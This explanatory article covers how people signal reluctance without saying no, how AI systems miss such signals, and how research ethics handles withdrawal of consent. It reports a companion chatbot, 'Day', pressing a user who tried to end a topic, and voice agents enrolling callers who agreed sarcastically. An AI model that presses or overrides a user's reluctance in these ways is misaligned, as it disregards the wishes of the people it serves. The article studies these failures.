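# Recognizing and honoring hesitation and implicit withdrawal in human–AI dialogue

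## What do hesitation and implicit withdrawal mean?

Hesitation and implicit withdrawal are ways people show, without saying so outright, that an earlier agreement may no longer stand. They pause, hedge, answer in fewer words, change the subject or start to say goodbye. People often do this with each other, and they do it with AI systems too. An AI system acting on someone's behalf then has to respond somehow, even if only by carrying on.

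Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a resignation email to her manager and send it. The assistant shows her the draft and asks whether to send it. She answers, "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine." Her answer is literally a yes, and it doesn't take back her request, but a friend who heard it would probably not send the email right away.

Hesitation is an observable delay, hedge or half-answer that may show a person is unsure or unwilling to go on. A hedge is wording that weakens a commitment, such as "I guess" and "maybe" in the user's reply. Implicit withdrawal is the act of ending or narrowing an earlier agreement through conduct or indirect wording. If the user had written "let me sleep on it" or "can you leave it in my drafts for now?", she would have withdrawn her agreement to sending the message without saying no.

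An explicit refusal directly declines or stops something, even when it is softened. "Sorry, I'd rather not send it today" is as much a refusal as "stop". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models turn down requests, lists softeners people commonly use, including apologies, hedges and explanations that come before the refusal. The models in the study mostly did without these, refusing explicitly 90% of the time and never hedging.

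A soft sign of reluctance is any cue short of an explicit refusal that raises the probability that the person does not want to continue. For example, suppose 100 users are asked to approve an email, and 10 of them do not want it sent. All 10 say yes anyway, but five of them hedge. Of the 90 who do want it sent, nine also hedge, because that is how they talk. Five of the 14 users who hedge are therefore reluctant, so a hedge raises the probability of reluctance from 10% to 36%. That makes it a soft sign, even though most of the users who hedged wanted the email sent. A cue is a soft sign when reluctant people produce it more often than willing people do (here 50% against 10%). How well real pauses and hedges distinguish the two groups is an empirical question.

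Hesitation is evidence of withdrawal, not withdrawal itself. A person who hesitates may be willing, unwilling or undecided. *Simple Features and Honest Calibration for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition in Video* (Kumar, Mishra and Lone, 2026) describes ambivalence and hesitancy as states of internal conflict, in which a person is unsure or pulled two ways at once. Someone in that state has not yet withdrawn, because she has not made up her mind. Whether her earlier yes still counts while she decides depends on one's view of ongoing consent, the idea that agreement must hold throughout an activity and can end at any time.

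### What a user can withdraw from

A user can withdraw from a topic, or from disclosing more about it. Suppose an assistant asks a user how her father's diagnosis has affected the family, and she writes, "it's ok I guess. do you know any good soup recipes?" She is done with the subject but happy to keep talking. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes real cases among 22 adults who chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers built. One participant, uncomfortable about talking with an AI, said her answers might be very short and give the chatbot little to continue with. Another answered Day's questions with questions of her own. When a third tried to end a topic, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..."

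Advice and persuasion are a little different, because the user often asked for them. A man asks whether he should move his savings into an index fund, and the assistant makes the case for it. He replies, "yeah, makes sense." The assistant adds two more reasons, and he answers, "ok. I'll have a think." He has the opinion he wanted and seems not to want more arguments.

The signs are harder to read in a role-play. Suppose a user sets up a detective story in which she plays the suspect and the assistant plays the interrogator. For half an hour she writes full-paragraph replies. Then the interrogator asks where the body is, and she types, "he says nothing." On the next turn she types, "maybe the guard comes in and ends it." The reluctance may be the character's, since a silent suspect is good drama, and she may be enjoying herself. Or it may be her own, and she may be using the plot to get out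 of a scene that has stopped being fun.

Users can also hesitate about an action the assistant is about to take, such as sending the resignation email. For example, an assistant finds 412 duplicate photos and asks whether to delete them, and the user says, "oh, that's a lot. um, ok." A topic usually ends when one side stops contributing to it, but the assistant will delete the photos if it takes that "ok" as approval, and the user may not be able to recover them.

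Lastly, a user can withdraw from the whole conversation. She might write "anyway, I should probably make dinner" and, when the assistant asks what she is making, reply "pasta lol." One participant in a study by Yun and colleagues signed off with "Lets talk later! I've got some stuff to do", and another said he usually ended a chat when he got bored. People can also just close the window, and then the assistant receives nothing.

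A person can withdraw from one of these without withdrawing from the others. The hesitation of the woman with the resignation email, if it means anything, may be only about sending it, or about sending it today. She may still want to keep the draft, intend to leave her job and be glad to talk it over.

### Things that look like reluctance

Many signs of reluctance have other causes. Suppose an assistant shows a user her draft and asks, "Shall I send it now, or schedule it for Monday at nine?" She replies, "hm, okay."

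She may be thinking. She may have written "hm" while rereading the second paragraph and "okay" because she was satisfied with it. If her reply took four minutes, she may have been typing on a train with a bad signal. Tiredness can also look like reluctance. One of Day's users said her approach to the chats depended on her mood and whether she was tired.

She may also lack knowledge she needs. If she doesn't know whether her contract requires a month's notice, she can't tell whether Monday is too late, and people say "hm, okay" when they can't judge and don't want to hold things up. Or the question may have confused her. It offered two options, and "okay" picks neither, though she might think she has just approved Monday.

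Hesitant wording may also be politeness. Some people soften nearly everything they say, sometimes as a courtesy to the listener. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a scoring guide for conversational receptiveness, roughly how open a speaker sounds to other views, that gives credit for hedges such as "I think", "it seems" and "I'm not fully sure". A hedge counts there as a sign of willingness to engage, so hedging can come from someone who is open to the conversation as well as someone who is withdrawing from it.

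Of the things that can be mistaken for withdrawal, disagreement with the answer causes the most trouble. A user may still want to resign by email today but find the draft too stiff. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) presents 480 test scenarios built around this kind of case. In one, a simulated user wants a cheap flight and would prefer to travel by day, but hasn't said so. When offered an option that doesn't fit, the user says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. The user still wants to fly, so dropping the booking would be a mistake, but so would booking that option.

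These explanations overlap. A person may be reluctant to send the email because she does not know her notice period, and she may not be able to say whether the uncertainty or the reluctance came first. Tone of voice helps a good deal, at least with the narrower question of whether someone is satisfied, but a person reading "hm, okay" on a screen cannot hear it. When Liu and colleagues played synthesized replies to human listeners, the listeners judged from the delivery whether the matter was settled, and they were right 92% of the time.

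### What a language model receives

A language model continues a sequence of text. In a text chat, the surrounding software splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The model doesn't receive clock times unless a developer adds them. It receives the tokens in order, but *ChronoState* (2026) points out that a token's position is not the same as elapsed time. So "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine" normally produces the same input whether the user typed it in four seconds or stared at the screen for twenty minutes first. Anything the user typed and then deleted is normally missing too.

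Developers can put a timestamp at the start of every message so that a model can see when it was sent. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given these timestamps could tell, as people can, when information from earlier in a conversation had gone stale and needed checking again. No model scored above 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Recognizing stale information is a different skill from noticing a reluctant pause, and the models are from 2025, but the result is a reason to doubt that timestamps would be enough for a model to notice such pauses.

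What survives in text is whatever the user types. The three dots after "I guess" are there because she put them there.

Voice can convey hesitation better than text, depending on how the system works. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs. In a cascaded system, one model turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. The language model receives only a transcript, and transcripts tend to leave out hesitations. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, ran a current speech recognizer on recordings of meetings in which people said "uh" or "um" 3,067 times. The recognizer correctly transcribed 201 of them. Kim could recover most of the rest from values inside the recognizer, so much of the information was available but left out of the transcript.

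Removing fillers such as "hmm" from a transcript can make it harder for a program to identify what an utterance is doing. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, trained programs to label utterances by function, such as agreeing or holding the floor, and then cleaned up the transcripts. On meeting recordings, one program's score fell from 0.593 to 0.550 (out of 1) without fillers, and to 0.485 after heavier cleaning that also removed punctuation. On telephone calls, removing fillers alone had mixed effects. Their list of fillers included "hmm", so the same cleaning would turn "hmm, okay" into "okay".

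In the second design, a single model processes the audio directly, but it waits for the user to stop speaking. OpenAI notes that because the system detects the end of a turn by silence, it can mistake a brief pause for the end. A user who says "I guess" and then stops to think might get a reply to "I guess". The third design, called full-duplex, listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't have to guess when a turn has ended. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that even in this design, a server still breaks the stream of speech into separate messages for the chat display and for parts of the company's analytics and safety systems, so a pause that the voice model receives may not reach them.

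Voice systems can also pick up how a person speaks without acting on it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) finds that audio models encode tone and hesitation but often do not use them. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems sign up volunteers for a food drive. When a synthesized caller agreed in a sarcastic voice, every system enrolled the caller in all five runs. Three of the four could identify the sarcasm when asked directly.

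Text alone can still reveal hesitancy. Kumar and colleagues tried to detect it in short interview videos, using words, voice, face and the timing gaps in the speech recognition output. The words were the strongest signal, even though only 7% of the transcripts contained any filler. They scored 0.811 on average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks hesitant videos above the rest, against 0.718 for the timing gaps. Guessing would score about 0.61, since 61% of the test videos showed hesitancy. The researchers' explanation is that participants were answering direct questions about their own habits, and people who feel conflicted about a habit usually say so. A user who approves an email with a three-word reply has much less room to express mixed feelings.

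### Misses and false alarms

An assistant that tries to notice reluctance can make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is a failure to notice real reluctance, such as when the assistant sends an email the user did not want sent. The assistant can also raise a false alarm by seeing reluctance where there is none. For example, it might hold back an email the user asked for because she said "maybe that's fine," when she had made up her mind and that is just how she talks.

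In the flight example, a miss means settling on the wrong flight, which Liu and colleagues call premature closure. Five text models that saw only the transcript stopped on a worse option in 69.7% of the simulated conversations. When the researchers told the models at each turn whether the user was satisfied, the figure fell to 26.7%.

Avoiding one error tends to produce more of the other. In the example of the 100 invented users, an assistant that accepts every yes raises no false alarms but misses all 10 reluctant users. If it treats every hedged yes as a withdrawal, it catches five of the reluctant users, still misses the five who said a plain yes, and wrongly delays nine people who wanted their email sent. The better approach depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A resignation is hard to take back once the manager has read it, while a short question takes a few seconds to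 answer. But a user who hears that question every time she says "maybe" will get tired of it.

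## How do people show reluctance without saying no?

The most detailed evidence about soft signs of reluctance comes from recorded conversations between people. Conversation analysts transcribe these down to the breaths and tenths of a second, and have found that people usually refuse in a recognizable way, without saying "no".

### How a refusal differs from an acceptance

People expect an answer to an invitation, so after someone asks "Do you want to come over?", whatever the other person does next will look like part of an answer, even if she does nothing.

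Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, compare two answers from one telephone call. When Rose suggests that Bea come and see her sometime, Bea starts to answer before Rose has finished, saying "I would like to." Elsewhere in the call, Rose offers her a cup of coffee that morning, and Bea makes her refusal clear without saying no. She breathes out, says "Well that's awfully sweet of you", adds that she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay by the phone.

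People tend to accept an invitation quickly and in few words. They tend to decline late, after a "well" or an "um", with some thanks, a hedge and a reason. Conversation analysts call this difference preference organization, with accepting as the preferred response and declining as the dispreferred one. The terms refer to these patterns, not to what anyone wants. In an example from *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015), a person feels obliged to offer a friend the last of her chocolates. Accepting is still the preferred response, even though she hopes the friend won't take them.

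The preferred answer to a question depends on its wording, and speakers sometimes change the wording when they sense disagreement. In a recording that conversation analysts often cite, one person asks whether a place has a good cook, in a form that favors a yes. The other person doesn't answer for 1.7 seconds, and the asker tries again with "Nothing special?" The other person says no and explains that everybody takes turns. The asker seems to have taken the silence as the beginning of a no and reversed the question so that the other person could say no without disagreeing.

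The same applies to the user with the resignation email. If the assistant asks "Shall I send it?", yes is the easy answer. Adding "Or shall I leave it in your drafts?" would let her hold off by agreeing to a suggestion.

### What a delay tells the listener

In ordinary conversation, the gap between turns is typically 200 to 300 milliseconds, but people need 600 milliseconds or more to plan even one word. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that listeners must start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. Because gaps are usually so short, a one-second gap is long enough to stand out. In one of their examples, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question, "Probably not."

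Kendrick and Torreira checked how reliable that inference is. They timed 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions from a set of 185 English telephone calls. They counted 123 responses as acceptances and the other 72, which contained no acceptance at all, as refusals. Most refusals did not come late, contrary to what earlier researchers had often written. The most common delay before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals. Refusals outnumbered acceptances only among responses that began after about 700 milliseconds, where they made up roughly two-thirds.

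That figure is based on few cases. The percentages Kendrick and Torreira report work out to about 18 refusals and 11 acceptances that began after 700 milliseconds. The other 54 refusals began sooner, so a listener who relied only on long gaps would miss three-quarters of all refusals.

The opening words were more informative. Replies that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, and those that began with "um" were refusals 67% of the time. Replies that began without either word or an audible breath were refusals 21% of the time.

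Delay was also more closely tied to how people phrased an answer than to whether they accepted. Kendrick and Torreira found 36 "qualified acceptances", which come with a condition or a hedge. For example, one woman agreed to a Sunday visit with "yes, as far as I know" because she still had to ask her husband. Based on the paper's percentages, about nine of the 11 late acceptances were qualified. "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine" would also count as a qualified acceptance, since "maybe" is one of the words the researchers looked for.

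A long gap before someone agrees can make them sound less willing. In an experiment by Roberts and Francis, which Kendrick and Torreira describe, people heard scripted exchanges in which someone agreed to a request after a gap of 200 to 1,200 milliseconds, then rated how willing that person was. The ratings barely changed for gaps of up to 700 milliseconds, then dropped between 700 and 800.

Those listeners gave their ratings after hearing the answer. Bögels and colleagues wanted to know what people expect before they hear it, so they used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They spliced a "yes" or a "no" onto 120 real requests, offers, proposals and invitations from Dutch telephone calls, after a gap of 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. Thirty-two people listened while the researchers measured the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word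 begins and is larger when the word fits its context poorly.

After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes", as though it surprised the listeners. The difference disappeared after the long gap, although the researchers had thought a delayed "yes" might then be the surprising answer. A second of silence seems to have left the listeners ready for either answer rather than expecting a refusal. They were overhearing strangers, and the refusals they heard gave no reason, so people may react differently in their own conversations.

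### Refusals that leave out "no"

Programs meant to prevent date rape have often taught young women to "just say no". In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) argue that this advice asks women to do something people rarely do in any setting. They held focus groups with 58 female school and university students, many of whom said that a bare "no" would feel rude or foolish. Instead, the women talked about saying "not yet", paying the man a compliment, or saying they couldn't have sex, because of illness for example, so they wouldn't have to say they didn't want to. Bea turned down the coffee in much the same way, with a compliment and a reason why she couldn't come.

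Kitzinger and Frith mainly argue that listeners normally understand such refusals. They draw on recordings of everyday talk about other things. In one, a speaker offers to show someone a few things on a computer and perhaps teach them some programming. After a pause, the other person says, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved." The first speaker replies that it's really interesting. People don't try to persuade someone who has already agreed, so the speaker must have understood the reply as a refusal. In another recording, someone asks for a favor, gets a weak "yeah", and after a moment says "please", treating even a yes as a probable no.

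Both askers use pursuit, which means trying again for acceptance after a refusal or a soft sign of reluctance. In these recordings, pursuit is evidence that the asker noticed the reluctance.

Kitzinger and Frith conclude that a woman should not have to say "no" for a man to understand that she is refusing sex. A man who claims he didn't understand is claiming not to know a pattern of refusal he uses himself in everyday life. They also think insisting on "no" can do harm, because it implies that every other kind of refusal is open to doubt. Their conclusion does not settle whether the law should treat an indirect refusal as binding.

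The argument has some gaps. The women were talking about refusing sex, and the researchers had no recordings of anyone doing it. Kitzinger and Frith also acknowledge that a transcript can show how a listener treated someone's words but not what the speaker intended. Their claim that people often take a pause of only two-tenths of a second as a refusal now looks doubtful. That is about the normal gap between turns, and Kendrick and Torreira found that gaps this short were no more typical of refusals than of acceptances. The wider argument doesn't depend on this claim, since it rests mostly on the wording of refusals and on how listeners respond to them.

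Kitzinger and Frith had no data from men, so O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006) held two focus groups with young men for *‘You Couldn't Say “No”, Could You?’*. The men could recognize refusals that did not contain the word "no", including very subtle nonverbal ones. Two groups is a small sample, and it is easier to recognize a refusal in a discussion than in the moment. Still, the finding makes it harder to blame coercion on men's failure to understand.

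### Resistance that the other person overrides

A person can notice someone's reluctance and press them to continue anyway. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962, the experimenter told each participant to give another person, the "learner", stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The participants did not know the shocks were fake. When they showed reluctance, the experimenter followed a script to press them to continue.

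*The repertoire of resistance* (Hollander, 2015) identifies six forms of resistance in recordings of Milgram's obedience experiments. Participants hesitated or fell silent, swore, laughed, spoke to the learner, prompted the experimenter to intervene, or tried to stop the session. Only the last comes close to an explicit refusal. People who completed the experiment also resisted. According to UW-Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side' may actually show how to keep it at bay*, those who eventually defied the experimenter began resisting earlier and resisted in more ways.

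The experimenter had four scripted prompts, which ran from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If a participant balked, he worked through them in order, and the session ended only if the participant still refused after the fourth. After each prompt, the participant had to resist again. Silence, a nervous laugh or a single "I want to stop" could not end the session. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 98% of the defiant participants tried at least once to stop. So did 19% of those who continued to the end, the group usually called obedient. It isn't possible to tell from the recordings how many of that 19% would have stopped if the experimenter had not prompted them.

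When a user tried to end a topic, the companion chatbot Day replied, "Come on, that's it?" This also called for another reply from the user, though far less was at stake.

### Repair and the stages of a goodbye

Some signs of reluctance come before any answer. Speakers use repair, such as asking "what do you mean?", to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, but it can also put off an unwelcome answer. In one of Kendrick and Torreira's transcripts, a man calls a woman and proposes "tomorrow night". After more than a second, she repeats, "Tomorrow night." He takes this as a question about the day and specifies Saturday. She then says, "I don't know about that."

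Her repetition may have been a check on the date, a way of gaining time, or both, and the caller couldn't tell which until she spoke again. Kendrick and Torreira left exchanges like this out of their timing analysis, so their figures don't measure how often repair comes before a refusal. Repair is therefore only a possible early sign of one. If a user who has asked for an email to go out replies "wait, today?", she may have misunderstood the timing or be having second thoughts. Either way, she needs an answer before the assistant sends anything.

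Leaving a conversation takes several steps as well. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks asked how two people on the telephone manage to stop talking at the same time. If one of them goes quiet, the other will wonder what is wrong. So they first let a topic run down. Then one of them says just "okay," "well" or "so," which Schegloff and Sacks call a pre-closing. This gives the other person a chance to bring up anything still unsaid. If she has nothing to add, she says "okay" too, and then they exchange goodbyes. A speaker can also begin to close by giving a reason to go, such as a crying baby or a meal to cook.

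The user who wrote "anyway, I should probably make dinner" was at the pre-closing stage. The assistant treated her reason for leaving as a new topic and asked what she was making. She replied "pasta lol", which answered the question but gave the assistant nothing to build on.

Between people, it is acceptable to raise something new after a pre-closing such as "anyway" or "okay, well," and the stage exists partly for that purpose. These phrases show that the speaker is ready to leave if nothing else comes up, but not that she objects to one more remark. If she starts to close again after the other person has raised something new, that is stronger evidence that she wants to go.

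### When the same signs mean something else

Long delays often come before acceptances, especially when a conversation has already hit resistance. In one call, Margy asks Emma to come and help with some bookkeeping. Emma says she isn't available, then offers to come down after she has eaten. Margy is silent for a full second, says "well", waits most of another second, and says "okay". Emma responds to this grudging yes by asking whether the work has to be done right away. Margy is giving up the plan she wanted, which may be why she takes so long to agree. Similarly, a user who has turned down two versions of an email and then pauses before approving the third may be coming around to it.

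A pause can also come before a yes that is hard to say for other reasons. In 2013, a Toronto council member asked the mayor, Rob Ford, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the previous two years. Ford said nothing for eight seconds, then answered, "Yes I have." The question was about the past, so he had nothing to accept or decline. His pause showed that the question was difficult, but not which answer he would give.

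Bögels and colleagues note that people also take longer to answer factual questions when they are less confident of the answer. *Expanded transition spaces* (Gardner and Mushin, 2015) lists other causes, found by earlier researchers, that have little to do with attitude, including searching for a word, not hearing properly, being puzzled about what the other person is offering, and having a speech impairment. A person who stammers may pause before a word she is sure of. Someone who talks through a communication device may need half a minute to give a willing yes. A 700-millisecond rule would class both as reluctant nearly every time they spoke.

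Normal timing also varies between languages. A comparison of ten languages, which *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarizes, found that answers to yes-or-no questions came after 208 milliseconds on average. The average ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, so a gap that is ordinary for a Danish speaker would be long for a Japanese speaker. Despite these differences, Bögels and colleagues report that confirming answers came reliably faster than disconfirming ones in seven of the ten languages.

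Some conversations have far longer gaps. Gardner and Mushin recorded elderly Aboriginal women in northern Australia speaking Garrwa, often mixed with a local creole and English. In one stretch of talk on a porch, nearly every turn followed a silence of 1.3 to 4.5 seconds, and nothing in the recording suggested that the women found this awkward. Gardner and Mushin found similar silences among Anglo-Australian couples at home alone in the evening. They suggest that the setting may matter more than culture, because people who are just sitting together feel little pressure to keep talking. Many users probably chat with a companion app in the same way.

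Other signs do appear across quite different languages. Pekarek Doehler, Polak-Yitzhaki and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response*, studied replies that open with a phrase like "I dunno" when the speaker isn't really claiming ignorance. Across their Czech, French, Hebrew and Mandarin recordings, 117 of 144 such replies were dispreferred, and the speaker looked away in 106 of those 117. They saw the same combination in a smaller set of Romanian recordings.

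Signs of reluctance also vary from person to person. If someone begins half her sentences with "well," saying it before an answer is only weak evidence that she is reluctant. Her friends know she has this habit, but an assistant in its first conversation with her doesn't know how she usually talks.

### What carries over to typed chat

The words carry over most easily to typed conversation. A user can type "well", "um", "I don't know", a compliment, a reason, a counteroffer such as "maybe Monday?" or a pre-closing such as "ok anyway". In the telephone calls, the opening words distinguished refusals from acceptances better than silence did.

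The percentages may not apply to typed conversation. Speakers often say "um" without planning to, whereas a person who types "um" has decided to include it. A typed "um" might be a stronger sign of doubt than a spoken one, or it might just be a joke. Kendrick and Torreira's 67% applies to telephone calls, so it isn't evidence either way.

Text lacks breaths, tone of voice and averted eyes. The loss of gaze matters because people often look away before dispreferred answers. Pekarek Doehler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of English conversation in which people looked away during 82% of their dispreferred answers to yes-or-no questions, but during fewer than half of their preferred ones.

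People also delay refusals in writing to some extent, at least with each other. Rendle-Short (2015), in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, examined 329 text-message exchanges and found that a reply to a request or invitation was much more likely to be a no than a yes if it took more than a minute to arrive. A cutoff of 700 milliseconds, taken from telephone calls, would therefore be useless in a chat window. A late text may also mean only that the person put the phone down to do something else.

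All of these studies are about people answering other people, and users may not answer software the same way. People soften refusals largely because a bare "no" can hurt or offend someone. A user who doesn't think a chatbot has feelings to hurt may simply type "no". If most users did that, a hedge would be a stronger sign of real doubt, because fewer hedges would be politeness. But some users are clearly polite to chatbots too. The participant who told Day "I've got some stuff to do" gave a chatbot the kind of excuse people give each other.

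## When does reluctance undo an earlier agreement?

A person who seems reluctant may or may not be withdrawing her earlier agreement. Medical researchers often face this problem, because someone who joined a study in January may not want another blood test in June. They have rules about leaving a study and, for some groups of participants, about what to do when someone is reluctant but doesn't ask to leave.

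### The right to withdraw

The Nuremberg Code allowed a participant to end an experiment if he had reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to him. Later rules dropped that condition. US federal regulations allow people to leave federally funded research at any time, without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. The Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, which covers medical treatment as well as research, allows a person to freely withdraw consent at any time. *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (Chwang, 2008) quotes all three, along with a 1988 list of patients' rights that allows someone to skip particular questions or leave a trial because he dislikes one of the investigators.

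The right to withdraw from a study mainly protects people from penalties for leaving. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, point out that American courts would not normally force someone to finish a clinical trial even if she had promised to. The right also lets her leave without losing anything she was already owed, such as her ordinary medical care. It doesn't entitle her to keep receiving the experimental drug.

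Knowing that a participant is free to leave isn't enough for a researcher to tell whether she is trying to. She might answer in single words and keep glancing at the door without saying she wants to stop.

### Ongoing consent in practice

Dementia researchers have thought more than most about when reluctance undoes an earlier agreement. Many of their participants cannot take in and weigh the information on a consent form, but they can often still show whether they want to take part. *Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia* (Dewing, 2008) describes a five-stage method for these participants called process consent.

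The first is background and preparation. The researcher asks staff or relatives for permission to approach the person, which does not count as consent on her behalf, and learns how she looks and acts when she is doing well. The researcher then establishes the basis for consent, starting by checking whether the person has the legal capacity to give it. If she doesn't, the researcher works out how far she can still make choices, and pays more attention to how taking part feels to her than to whether she remembers the details.

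The third stage is initial consent, which researchers often seek with pictures or objects instead of a long form. For a study of wandering that involved filming, Dewing let people handle the video camera. In the fourth stage, ongoing monitoring, the researcher revisits that initial consent. Craig, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the experiences of people living with dementia in Dementia Friendly Communities*, planned to check consent again at the beginning and end of each part of their data collection. They call the fifth stage feedback and support.

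Dewing wants researchers to ask how they know the person is consenting, how she understands her consent, and how she would show reluctance or objection. These signs differ from person to person. If a woman always folds her napkin when she is upset, only someone who knows this about her will recognize the sign. The method therefore depends heavily on the researcher's skill and on time spent with the person, and an assistant has spent no time with a new user.

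Earlier wishes can also conflict with present ones. A woman who supported medical research all her life may now push the microphone away. Dewing argues that giving priority to the past person treats the present one as inferior.

In research with children, a parent usually gives the legal consent, and the researcher asks the child for assent, which is agreement shown in words or conduct. Dissent is an objection shown in the same ways. *Beyond yes or no* (Mills, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes work with more than 600 children and young people on games that teach them to handle everyday legal problems. Drawing on earlier studies, it lists silence, hesitation, disengagement, nonsense answers and changes in body language as possible signs of dissent. It also reports that children often believe they must carry on once they have agreed.

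Mills and colleagues gave the children an illustrated "assent mat", which explained their rights and let them set the terms of their participation. Some schools used an opt-out arrangement, and nobody opted out beforehand, perhaps because the schools had endorsed the project so strongly. During the sessions, though, children used the mat to choose when and how far to join in. The researchers don't give counts, but it seems that some reluctance showed only after the formal chance to refuse.

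Some studies have a fixed procedure for responding to reluctance. *Better Conversations with Primary Progressive Aphasia and other rare dementias (BCPPA plus)* (Talbot, Keogh and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a trial of online conversation training for people with dementia and their partners. If a participant shows verbal or nonverbal signs of refusal or reluctance, a team member will revisit the decision with them and withdraw them if they continue to decline. If a participant who has lost the capacity to consent during the study shows signs of reluctance, the team will withdraw them without revisiting the decision.

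That difference makes sense. A person who can say what she wants should be asked, but if she can't, signs of reluctance may be the best evidence anyone will have of her wishes.

When a person seems reluctant, others still have to work out what she is objecting to. Lagerlund, Thunborg and Sandborgh (2022), in *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, filmed caregivers in a Swedish nursing home as they helped two women with Alzheimer's disease to move. Any sign that a woman was unwilling to take part in the study would have ended the filming at once and removed her from the study. One of the women cried out and tensed when caregivers turned her in bed. To judge whether she objected to taking part, the researchers relied on a physiotherapist's observations and on caregivers who knew her. They filmed her 12 times, so they evidently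 decided that she did not object.

The caregivers couldn't stop turning her because she needed the care, so the researchers looked for a cause. She had a condition that makes muscles resist movement involuntarily, and being moved without warning seemed to make it worse. The caregivers began telling her what was coming, holding her hands and waiting for her to respond. She showed less discomfort, and the median time for a turn rose from 57 seconds to 137. This is a single case, but it shows that an apparent refusal can be an objection to how something is done.

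Guidance differs on whether a likely benefit to the person can justify overriding their reluctance. MRCT Center's *Dissent* (2024), a glossary entry for people considering a clinical study, advises researchers to honor both verbal and nonverbal dissent. It adds that they sometimes might not do so when the research is likely to benefit the person, but should make every effort to explain why. University of Alberta's *Assent, Dissent and Third-Party Consent on Behalf of Others* summarizes the Canadian rule, under which researchers must respect signs that a person doesn't wish to take part, and mentions no such exception. The exception is easiest to defend when a study offers a sick child a treatment she needs, and would be hard to apply to a chatbot that prolongs a conversation because its developers think the user would enjoy it.

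### Withdrawing from part of an agreement

People often want to stop part of what they agreed to and carry on with the rest. Oxford's NPEU Clinical Trials Unit runs trials with premature and sick babies, collecting data from hospital records and parent questionnaires. A parent may be tired of the questionnaires but happy for the trial to keep using the records. If the only choice is to stay in or leave, the trial loses data that the parent was willing to give.

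NPEU's *Participant “withdrawal” from a study* (2025) explains that the unit is replacing the term "withdrawal" with "change of consent" and adapting its systems to record which part of the consent has changed. The new term also covers parents who want to do more than they first agreed to. An all-or-nothing choice can make leaving harder, because parents may feel that they are letting the trial down or making their earlier effort pointless. The Philosophical Salon's *Consent is not a Contract* similarly objects that treating consent as a contract makes it all-or-nothing.

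CU Anschutz's *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (2021) summarizes an article by Warren Capell, Matthew Wynia and others. They argue that researchers may require passive follow-up, such as checking medical records, for participants who have left a trial's other procedures, as long as the researchers told them about this requirement at the start.

Withdrawal also cannot always undo what happened before it. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) concerns cell lines that laboratories can multiply indefinitely and send around the world, which makes it hard to act on a donor's change of mind. Schaefer and Wertheimer argue that the reasons for letting people leave a trial do not automatically give them control over data already collected, though privacy might be a separate reason to give them that control.

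A user who goes quiet when a companion app asks about her divorce may be withdrawing from the question, from the whole subject, or from letting the app remember what she has already said. If the app only drops the question, it may still raise the subject later or keep what she told it. Timing matters more when a user agrees to let an assistant send her resignation email and then hesitates. Before the email is sent, she can easily change her mind. Afterward, she is in much the same position as a donor whose cells have already been used, because withdrawing her agreement can't undo what has been done.

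### The argument for checking or stopping

Most of these practices can be defended with the same short argument:

1. Permission covers only what the person still permits.
2. Reluctance is evidence that her permission has lapsed or narrowed.
3. Whoever wants to proceed can usually check cheaply.

So whoever wants to proceed should check or stop.

Schaefer and Wertheimer object to the claim that permission covers only what the person still permits. They imagine a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a hotel by June 1 or pay a penalty. In May he would rather not finish, and keeps going only because of the penalty. If every agreement needed continual consent, nobody could enforce this contract, and business would become impossible. If the contract is acceptable, then a need for continual consent can't be why participants may leave research without a penalty.

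Schaefer and Wertheimer base the right to withdraw from research on five other reasons. Researchers know more about the study than participants do. Nobody can predict how burdensome it will feel. Researchers can recruit extra people in case some leave, but participants cannot insure themselves against a bad experience. Research often involves people's bodies, which society protects more strongly than their property. And the public trusts research more when people can leave. Where these reasons are weak, as with a harmless questionnaire after the treatment has ended, Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether participants could agree in advance to a penalty for leaving.

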